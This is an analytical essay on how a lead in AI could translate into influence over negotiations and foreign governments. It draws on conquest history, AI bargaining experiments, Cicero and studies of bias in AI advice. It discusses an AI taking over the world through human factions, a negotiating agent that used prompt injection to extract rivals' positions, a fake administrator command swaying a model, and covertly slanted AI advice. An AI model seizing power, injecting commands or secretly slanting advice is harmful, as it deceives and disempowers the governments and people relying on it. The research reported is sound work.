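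Intelligence affects how a prize is divided less than one might expect. In the study of business students, highly intelligent people created more value for the two sides together but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*. Their overall performance was not significantly better. However, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein combined many studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that cognitive ability helps predict results, contrary to a long-standing view among researchers.

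The students' results fit the idea that intelligence is most useful for finding deals that link several issues. A state that leads in AI might therefore become a popular negotiating partner, because other states would gain from its proposals too. It could then influence other states through treaties that nobody would otherwise have thought of, which is different from making rivals give way. However, the participants were all human, and only experiments with AI negotiators can show whether a much larger gap in intelligence would have a different effect.

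### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the boldest historical case for diplomatic skill. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

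Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these conquests. He argues that if Cortés had given 500 local warriors his equipment, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He proposes that the conquerors also had better "strategic and diplomatic cunning", gained from earlier expeditions. They knew how to recruit allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He concludes that an AI with a moderate advantage in technology and diplomacy might take over much of the world by working through human factions.

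One commenter objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in both American empires, while Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and people there had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. He later said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's conquests support him on this point, because they involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso had more help from home, and he wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than whole empires.

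Historians have raised a more damaging objection, that Cortés may not have directed the alliance at all. His most important partners came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcaltecs first fought the Spaniards and then joined them for their own reasons, supplying food, local knowledge and tens of thousands of warriors.

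The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the book, Restall argues that the Tlaxcaltecs chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula on the way, to punish a former ally that had gone over to the Aztecs. He also describes the final siege as largely a war among local nobles. HistoryNet reports that Restall regards Cortés as "a mediocre captain" and cites his failures in Honduras and California as evidence. Cañizares-Esguerra finds Restall's account persuasive but complains that it restores the local rulers' importance while still treating the Spaniards as solely responsible for the violence.

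Kokotajlo's essay anticipates part of this objection. It argues that if the conquerors had no special cunning, the precedent is even more worrying, because a small force can succeed without it. That is a reasonable warning about takeovers, but it gives up the claim that matters for diplomacy, that better negotiators win more allies. If Restall is right, Cortés's most important advantage was arriving where a powerful state already wanted to fight the Aztecs. An AI leader could look for such rivalries and might be very good at finding them, but it would also need to offer something its allies wanted, as Cortés did with his soldiers, horses and cannon.

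The Tlaxcaltecs' later experience shows why such an alliance would be harder to form today. Carballo explains that states in the region normally taxed those they defeated and left them to govern themselves, so Spain's allies expected something similar. Spain instead imposed direct rule and broke many of its agreements, although Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. The Tlaxcaltecs could not have known how strong Spain would become in Mexico. A government deciding whether to help an AI leader against its rivals could see the factories being built, and would have good reason to ask what the leader's promises would be worth once the factories were finished.

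## What AI negotiators have achieved so far

The negotiators at Vienna, in Iceland and in the psychologists' experiments were all human, so the differences in ability between them were limited. An actor with a large AI lead might face a much less able counterpart. Experiments in which AI models bargain with each other or with people give some idea of how much that gap could matter. Most of them involve bargaining over prices, because researchers can then measure exactly how much each side gained.

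### A week of haggling at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude buy and sell employees' belongings on their behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each volunteer then got an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

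Anthropic had secretly run the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, and one of those runs determined who got what. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. By comparing sales of the same item across runs, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was $20.05 and the median $12, so each advantage was about an eighth of the mean price, or a fifth of the median. Together they imply that an item would sell for $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus.

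People with the weaker model didn't notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A government with weaker AI might also sign a poor deal without realising it, although its officials would check the terms, which these volunteers had little reason to do.

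The volunteers were colleagues trading things they no longer wanted, and one of them asked Claude to be nice and not haggle. Anthropic also warns that the price differences may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because Opus may have found better opportunities.

### Better models, better instructions or more patience

Larger models usually get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and houses in simulated sales. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and kept prices higher as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the choice of buyer changed the discount by up to 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. This may be because only the sellers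 knew the wholesale cost, and a capable model can make more use of private information.

OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average as a seller, and GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit. Some agents also violated their instructions by spending more than the buyer's budget or selling below cost. A similar mistake in diplomacy could commit a country to something its government had ruled out.

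*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the share of the gains won by leading models varied by up to 50 points, and attributes this to their bargaining strategies rather than their size.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition that shows how much strategy can matter when the model stays the same. In the competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

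Agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where several issues were at stake. In the deals they completed, however, they got worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms but created less total value for the two sides. The overall winner did well by working out its goals, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and claimed more value than 93 percent of its rivals, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied.

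The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing AIs reveal their bargaining positions. This technique could greatly help a state with an AI lead learn the worst deal another government would accept, but it works only if that government lets a vulnerable AI read the state's messages. The agent also ranked in the bottom 4 percent for how its counterparts felt afterwards, which would be a serious drawback for a state that has to negotiate with the same governments for decades.

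At Anthropic, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. The two results are compatible because the employees made passing requests in a short interview, while the competitors spent days testing and revising their instructions.

The bargaining situation can matter more than either the model or its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had three companies' best models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. In bargaining between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini did better in both roles. The buyer got 54.3 percent of the gains when Gemini was buying and 43.0 percent when GPT was, a difference of 11.3 points. Changing which side lost more from delay had three times that effect. Buyers got 80.6 percent when they lost little and the seller lost a lot, and 46.1 percent when it was the other way round. Rubinstein's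 bargaining model also predicts an advantage for the more patient side, but a larger one, with buyers getting 91.4 and 13.1 percent in the two cases.

### People, language models and purpose-built programs

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players swapped coloured chips that each of them privately valued differently, so everyone could gain from trading. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. Bayesian agents are programs that update their estimate of what the others value whenever someone accepts or refuses an offer, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

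In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains and GPT-4o 62 percent. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent across all versions. GPT-4o's results were similar to people's, but its behaviour was quite different. People mostly proposed even swaps, while the language models often gave away more chips than they asked for, and other models readily accepted. The groups never played each other, so the experiment can't show who would win, but a habit of conceding would be a disadvantage against a tougher opponent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier research in which people exploited language models through adversarial prompts and persistence.

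GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models seem better at finding deals that benefit both sides. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each negotiated with copies of themselves and created significantly more joint value than pairs of people did. This fits the finding that intelligent students increased the total value of a deal more than their own share of it. However, two copies of one model may understand each other unusually easily.

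Programs built only for bargaining can still beat some language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reports a tournament among nine such programs in a simulated freight market. Nine language models also played against three of the programs. Against the two strongest, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of those two programs calculated which offer had the best expected payoff, and the other had learned to imitate good offers.

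This is weak evidence about the best AI, because the language models were small enough to run on one workstation. One of them closed almost no deals because it couldn't answer within 90 seconds. The most capable, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264 compared with $1,163 for the best program, though the difference could be due to chance.

The tournament is more informative about competition. One program had learned to bargain only in one-to-one negotiations. Playing a haulier, it found a customer 62 percent of the time in a balanced market but only 16 percent when customers were scarce and could choose a rival. An AI leader that always drove a hard bargain might similarly lose partners if another power offered them easier terms.

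### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The best-known AI negotiator, Cicero, came before all of these. Meta built it in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then all move at the same time. They need each other's help to win quickly, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains how Cicero combined planning with conversation. A planning program first predicted what each player would do, given the board and the messages so far. It modelled players as pursuing their own interests but otherwise behaving much as people had in past games. It then chose a move for Cicero and a move for the player it was messaging, one that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly accept. A language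 model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games turned this plan into a message, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much. Cicero updated the plan every time it sent or received a message.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants. Only one player said they suspected it was a bot.

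Cicero's success seems to owe more to planning than to persuasion. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) organised 24 more games and told the human players that an AI was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded players' intended moves before each round of talks, then checked whether players switched to moves someone had suggested.

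| Sender of messages to human players | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages that broke a commitment | Messages players thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 10.9% | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Other people | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |

Cicero was half as persuasive as a person. It kept its word more reliably than people did, but players suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. By their own account, people lied in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of their messages to each other. By the end of a game, they could usually tell which players were Cicero.

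In another test, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, some of them unable to send messages. The best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. Playing France, the strongest country, added 2.8 compared with playing an average one, so a good starting position helped Cicero 14 times as much as being able to talk.

General-purpose models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them as France against six copies of a small model, and the larger ones generally scored higher. In a separate test of persuasion, lies and apologies won over a small model much more often than reasoned argument did. A fake administrator's command shifted the model's allegiance more than twice as far as the most effective of these tactics,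 but there is no reason to expect a foreign minister to respond the same way.

Other players may soon copy a strong player's new ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, saw a related Meta program play Germany as a naval power, a strategy experienced players usually avoid. He then used some of the program's ideas in his own play.

### How foreign ministries use AI

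Ministries have mostly adopted AI for paperwork and public statements. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a report by a former diplomat for Harvard's Belfer Center, gives several examples. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to routine emails, such as those about lost passports, for officers to approve or edit. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson for consular announcements in 2024. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, used ChatGPT to write talking points for an international meeting and found them "close enough to be scary" to the ones his department had supplied.

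Slunkin also reports that diplomats use AI to study their counterparts' biographies, draft bilateral agreements and test negotiating arguments. These uses are closer to bargaining, but he gives no example of AI changing the terms of a treaty. He says many diplomats are teaching themselves to use it.

His proposals are more ambitious. He wants the US State Department to train models on decades of cables, treaty texts and intelligence reports, and use them to simulate how adversaries would answer American offers. Later, diplomats might practise against a "virtual twin" of a particular negotiator, or run thousands of negotiations between two AIs. In his invented example, the system predicts that mentioning a 1963 treaty, along with offers on oil and prisoners, would make a deal 34 percent more likely. A ministry would struggle to check such a figure, because it can hold that negotiation only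 once. Rehearsal could still help diplomats find weak arguments and unexpected objections, even if the forecasts were poor.

### From selling a bicycle to signing a treaty

The skills that worked in these experiments should be useful to diplomats. Thorough preparation helps in any negotiation, and a trade agreement with hundreds of tariffs gives an AI many chances to find exchanges that benefit both sides. Trade talks are also the nearest diplomatic equivalent to haggling, since a tariff can take almost any value. However, *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade negotiations between AI agents, describes its scope as "bounded" and "non-predictive".

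Other treaties are less like a sale. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 where Haiku got $38, and it could have settled on any price in between, but joining an alliance or admitting weapons inspectors is a yes-or-no decision. Governments can often make room for compromise by adding money or other issues to the deal. But a mistake would do far more harm than it did in the office market, where an agent that failed to agree kept its bicycle.

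The agents at Anthropic also had full authority to close a deal. Diplomats need approval from ministers and often a parliament, which is partly why Slunkin expects negotiation to be the hardest part of their work to automate. Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate refused to ratify it. An AI could help by predicting what each parliament would accept, but it could not make the other country's parliament vote sooner. That delay matters when a capability lead may last only months.

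Agreements between states are also harder to enforce. Anthropic's employees handed over their goods in person to colleagues they would see again, while states often have no court that can make a powerful government keep its word. Diplomacy is a better test in this respect, and Cicero did well there while being largely honest. But its games lasted about two hours, while a treaty may depend on trust for 30 years. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that Cicero didn't consider how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game.

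The biggest obstacle to carrying these results over to diplomacy is that governments would know which country or company led in AI, whereas Haiku's users had no idea that they were at a disadvantage. A government could refuse to negotiate, insist on human negotiators in a closed room, or leave the most sensitive issues off the agenda. Refusing would hurt it if it badly needed a deal. Cicero's human opponents had to keep playing, but they were still more suspicious and lied more when they knew they were facing an AI.

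A government could also bring its own AI, which would reduce the leader's advantage to the difference between the two models. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, the bargaining range covered 20 percent of its value. The 11.3-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would be worth about 2 percent of the territory, and a 50-point gap would be worth 10 percent. A secret model far ahead of both might win more, up to the limits of the range. A government without a good model would have to rent one, and the best available might belong to the leader it was negotiating with.

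## Governments that rely on a leading power's AI advisers

When officials use a leading power's AI for routine work, such as summarising a report on ports or drafting a pensions bill, they will return the next day with more questions, which gives that power many chances to influence them. Nobody in the ministry might object to this use, though someone probably would if the government rented the same AI to prepare for talks with the power that supplies it, because the risk there is obvious.

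### From convenience to dependence

Suppose a small country's transport ministry must choose one of nine companies to run its main port, and an official asks the leading power's AI adviser to compare the bids. The leading power gains political influence from this only if several conditions hold.

1. The ministry uses the AI for work that matters. The AI has to be clearly better or cheaper than the ministry's own analysts, and security officials have to let it near real decisions.
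2. The AI shapes what the minister sees. Someone has to cut nine bids down to a page, and whoever does so decides what to leave out. This makes little difference if the minister already has a favourite or gets other briefings.
3. The ministry loses the ability to check the advice. Its port specialists retire or stop practising, and it doesn't replace them.
4. The supplier exploits its position. It can slant the advice, provided that it cares who runs the port and can hide its preference. It can also threaten to withdraw the AI, provided that the ministry has no good substitute.

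Expertise can fade much faster than civil servants' decades-long careers suggest, so losing it may not be the slowest step. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, and spotting a growth is a much narrower skill than judging a port contract.

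A slanted answer from the AI can mislead an official on the first day of use, especially on a subject the ministry never understood. The leading power can't pressure the ministry by threatening to withdraw the AI until the ministry has come to need it.

### What governments have adopted so far

Some leaders already ask AI for advice. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. A few months earlier the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would use AI to draft and revise laws, and it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster.

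Suppliers are encouraging such use. OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme with a goal of 10 national or regional projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). The company aims to move countries from basic use to "deeper adoption", including in public services, according to its *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). In 2026 it added work on health, disaster preparedness and cybersecurity. A related education programme has begun in Estonia, Greece, Kazakhstan, Jordan and several other countries, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*. Invezz's *From UK to US* (2025) also lists agreements with the British, American and Emirati governments.

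These agreements show that governments are willing to buy from OpenAI, but not that any ministry lets OpenAI's models choose between policies. An agreement on AI for schools also gives the supplier little influence over a treaty.

An OpenAI statement on security describes building an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" and working closely with the American government. That government's American AI Exports Program bundles chips, models and applications into packages for foreign buyers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), US officials will present approved packages abroad. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

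Groups of companies had filed 78 applications by July 2026. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the Trump administration also planned to name more than two dozen companies as champions, to help them win foreign customers from Chinese rivals. But a sale that would have happened anyway adds nothing to American influence. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals the industry would pursue regardless.

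A leader can also decide who gets its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses this arrangement, called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker one, so it could offer exclusive access to that class for only about two months.

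### National leanings in AI advice

AI models already give different foreign-policy advice depending on who made them and which country is asking. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 scenarios, varying the countries in them. In one scenario, a country considers a border treaty unfair, and the model must advise accepting the treaty or sending troops to occupy the disputed area. In the escalation scenarios, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more aggressive action than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A ministry's choice of supplier could therefore have affected whether its AI recommended sending troops.

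All seven models also showed some bias between countries, often recommending more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The seven included American, French and Chinese models, so this pattern probably comes from the text they all learned from, not from any supplier's plan. The models are old now, but newer ones have leanings too.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models on 5,600 pairs of invented incidents, such as war crimes or naval violations. The incidents in each pair were identical except that the aggressor and the victim were swapped. Another AI scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15, and human annotators checked a sample. Any two long answers differ a little, so the researchers compared the scores for real rivals with those for fictional countries and for pairs such as France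 and Germany. Every model was less consistent about the real rivals, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The differences were mostly in wording, in how serious the harm sounded and in who got the blame.

Two Chinese models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family were especially inconsistent about China. Their inconsistency scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher for incidents involving China than for other rivalries, while no other model's rose by more than 0.55. Much of their overall inconsistency came from accepting an incident as plausible when one country was the aggressor and rejecting it when the other was. They did this in 22 and 14 percent of the pairs involving real rivals. The score measures unequal treatment and doesn't show which side benefits. Still, an adviser that won't accept that a particular country might attack is of little use in planning for that attack.

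A ministry can't reliably remove such leanings by asking for neutral advice. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) found that models favoured particular countries' accounts of disputed historical events, and that simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect. Models also don't automatically favour their client's country. When Abboud and colleagues told the models a user's nationality, the answers often changed, but on balance they barely shifted in favour of the user's country.

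### How far a deliberate slant can move a choice

The leanings in these tests seem to be largely accidental. A leading power that wanted influence would aim its slant at particular decisions, and could put it into drafts as well as recommendations. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In a ministry, the text may matter more than the writer's opinion, because a junior official's draft can become law.

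Some of the best evidence on steering people's choices between unfamiliar options comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. The last column in the table shows, on average, what share of a reader's guesses about promoted titles were right. Readers who noticed nothing count as zero.

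| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored title | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored titles first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

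Compared with the search engine, the openly promotional chatbot had a persuasion rate of (61.2 − 22.4)/(100 − 22.4), or 50 percent. Hiding its aim reduced the rate to 24 percent, still more than most political messages achieve. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people picked. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share of readers in the three persuasion groups who preferred their book to a dollar in cash was only about 5 percentage points lower.

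These effects are far larger than those of eight weeks of stealth persuasion about basic income, probably mainly because the readers had come for a recommendation and had no prior view of most titles. An official comparing nine port operators is in a similar position, at least at first. But the readers lost almost nothing by choosing badly, and no losing publisher was there to complain. The eight rejected port operators would complain loudly and might sue. Slanted advice should therefore work best on decisions with no organised losers, such as which technical standard to adopt or which experts to invite to a meeting.

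### Choosing which positions an AI will argue

A supplier could also gain influence without giving anyone false advice. Hackenburg and colleagues consider a dispute in which both sides have equal access to the most persuasive AI. The company that built the AI can still tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. Making access fairer doesn't solve this problem, because the power lies with the supplier.

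A cabinet might be divided over whether to build a national computing centre or keep renting from the leading power. If the finance ministry asks the leading power's AI to make the case for renting, it gets an excellent brief. If the industry ministry asks for the case for building, the AI politely declines, and the ministry's staff have to write the brief themselves. AI has already out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations with the public. Ministers would be harder to persuade, but the industry ministry would still start with the less persuasive brief.

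The industry ministry would easily notice if an AI adviser refused outright to help, and could ask another company's AI. A slightly weaker brief that left out the best argument would be much harder to detect, because the ministry may have lost the expertise to recognize a good one.

### Kemmerer's missions and Russia's Western advisers

Governments took advice from leading powers long before AI. Between 1923 and 1931 Edwin Kemmerer, a Princeton economist, led financial missions to Colombia, Chile, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Each government hired him privately, though American officials welcomed his work. He recommended a central bank, the gold standard and stricter bank supervision. The governments generally enacted his draft laws quickly and with few changes.

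Few foreign advisers have had a better record than Kemmerer, but much of it reflects what his clients already wanted. Colombia's congress had authorised a central bank in 1922, the year before he arrived. The historian Paul Drake describes in *The Money Doctor in the Andes* (1989) how governments hoped that Kemmerer's approval would reassure American lenders. Hiring a foreign expert also let ministers present one political side's policy as neutral science.

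By the time Kemmerer reached Peru in 1931, American loans had stopped, and Peru stopped paying its foreign debts that year. All five countries had abandoned the gold standard by the end of 1932. They kept the central banks, which were useful to their own governments. Kemmerer probably influenced how and when these countries reformed more than whether they did.

Western economists in Russia in the 1990s also worked with people who largely agreed with them. Jeffrey Sachs of Harvard and the Swedish economist Anders Åslund began advising Boris Yeltsin's government in late 1991. Yegor Gaidar, who ran its economic policy, had been discussing market reforms with other young Russian economists since the 1980s. He freed most prices in January 1992. The advisers had much less success with Russians who disagreed. The central bank kept lending heavily to state enterprises later in 1992, and Sachs and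 Åslund resigned in January 1994.

The US government paid another group of Harvard advisers to help Russia with privatisation and financial markets. It later sued, alleging that two of them had made personal investments in Russia while advising on its markets, and Harvard paid $26.5 million to settle in 2005. The government took years to discover this conflict of interest, even though it was paying the advisers. A ministry with no access to an AI supplier's training data or internal instructions would find a hidden interest even harder to discover.

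In both cases the advice had most effect where powerful local people already wanted it, and Kemmerer's also came with the prospect of loans. An AI adviser brings no loans by itself, although packages in the American exports programme may get federal financing. Its large advantage over human advisers is that it could work for every department at once and stay for years, whereas Kemmerer spent a few months in each country on a few laws. It could influence thousands of minor decisions that no foreign economist had time for and on which no local politician had taken a side.

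### The threat to withdraw the adviser

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use a network against others that depend on it. Such networks often concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finances, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

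An AI adviser would give its supplier similar opportunities to watch the government using it. A ministry's questions reveal what it fears, which options it has rejected and perhaps the worst deal it would accept. Knowing that worst deal would be especially valuable to a leading power negotiating with the same government. A contract can forbid the supplier to read the questions, but the government may be unable to check whether the supplier complies.

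Cutting a government off from a leading power's AI would probably hurt less than cutting a bank off from SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so it can't easily move to a rival system alone, whereas a ministry can switch to another AI without waiting for anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI saves a government $100 million a year, the best alternative would save $80 million, and switching would cost $30 million once. Withdrawal would then cost the government $50 million in the first year and $20 million each year after. To avoid that, the government might drop a small tax on foreign technology companies, but it would be very unlikely to leave an alliance. The threat grows as the capability lead widens and as the government builds more of its work around one system.

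In March 2025 the United States used a similar threat against Ukraine, with intelligence instead of AI. It paused military aid and then stopped sharing intelligence. The pressure worked within about a week. Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored the aid and intelligence sharing. But Ukraine was fighting a war, had no equal substitute for American intelligence and was also losing military aid, so the case can't show what withdrawing intelligence alone would have achieved.

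Threatening to cut off one customer also warns the others. After Western politicians discussed cutting Russia off from the SWIFT bank messaging network in 2014, Russia began building its own. An AI company has more to lose than a state, because its foreign customers pay for its next model and might leave after seeing it punish one of them. A state might care less about the lost sales and order the company to act anyway.

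### Several suppliers, local models and audits

The simplest protection is to keep more than one supplier. Kristersson uses both an American and a French model, so either company's withdrawal would be only a nuisance. Competition between the great powers also helps, because a government that can credibly turn to China should get better terms from Washington, and vice versa. Stan reports that, according to Chinese state media, Beijing cleared the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax in October 2026 to take their models overseas.

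Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Once a ministry is running its own copy, nobody else can withdraw it or read the questions officials ask it. These models are some months behind the best ones, which may matter little for summarising bids. But running a model locally doesn't remove any slant it has. The inconsistent Qwen3.5 models are open-weight, and a ministry that downloaded them would get their treatment of China too.

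Local models also need chips, over which the United States has considerable control. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company building a data centre may therefore have more trouble getting chips than an American-owned company in Malaysia. Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

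Some countries are trying to become more independent. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025, a model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* uses the word "sovereign" more loosely, for a programme that helps governments build AI "in coordination with the U.S. government". The programme's first project is a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with partners that include Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco. The Emirates would host the cluster but still depend on American technology. They have some leverage because the agreement includes Emirati investment in OpenAI's American data centres.

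Audits can help with slant, which may persist even if a ministry uses a second supplier or runs the model on a local computer. The ministry could swap the countries in a question and compare the answers, as Abboud and colleagues did. It could also swap the company names on two port bids. These tests work best for general leanings. A supplier that wanted to influence one contract could behave impartially in every test and change the model's instructions during the week of the decision.

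Comparing advice from rival suppliers would make such a targeted slant harder to hide, since an American and a Chinese company would seldom favour the same bidder. The comparison would not reveal a bias that all the models share, such as the tendency to recommend more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. To find a shared bias, a government needs officials who still know enough to disagree with all the models.

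## Detection, attribution and backlash

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Detection is noticing that the operation exists; attribution is establishing publicly, with evidence, who ran it; and backlash is whatever the operator suffers as a result, such as lost votes, lost customers or sanctions. If a ministry's AI adviser slanted a port contract, for example, the ministry would have to notice the slant, show who was responsible and penalise the supplier.

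The gaps between detection, attribution and backlash can be long. In May 2026 Russian operators apparently sent schools a fake email from Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but OpenAI didn't connect the email to Russia until October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators' immediate penalty was losing their ChatGPT accounts.

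### Who notices an operation, and how soon

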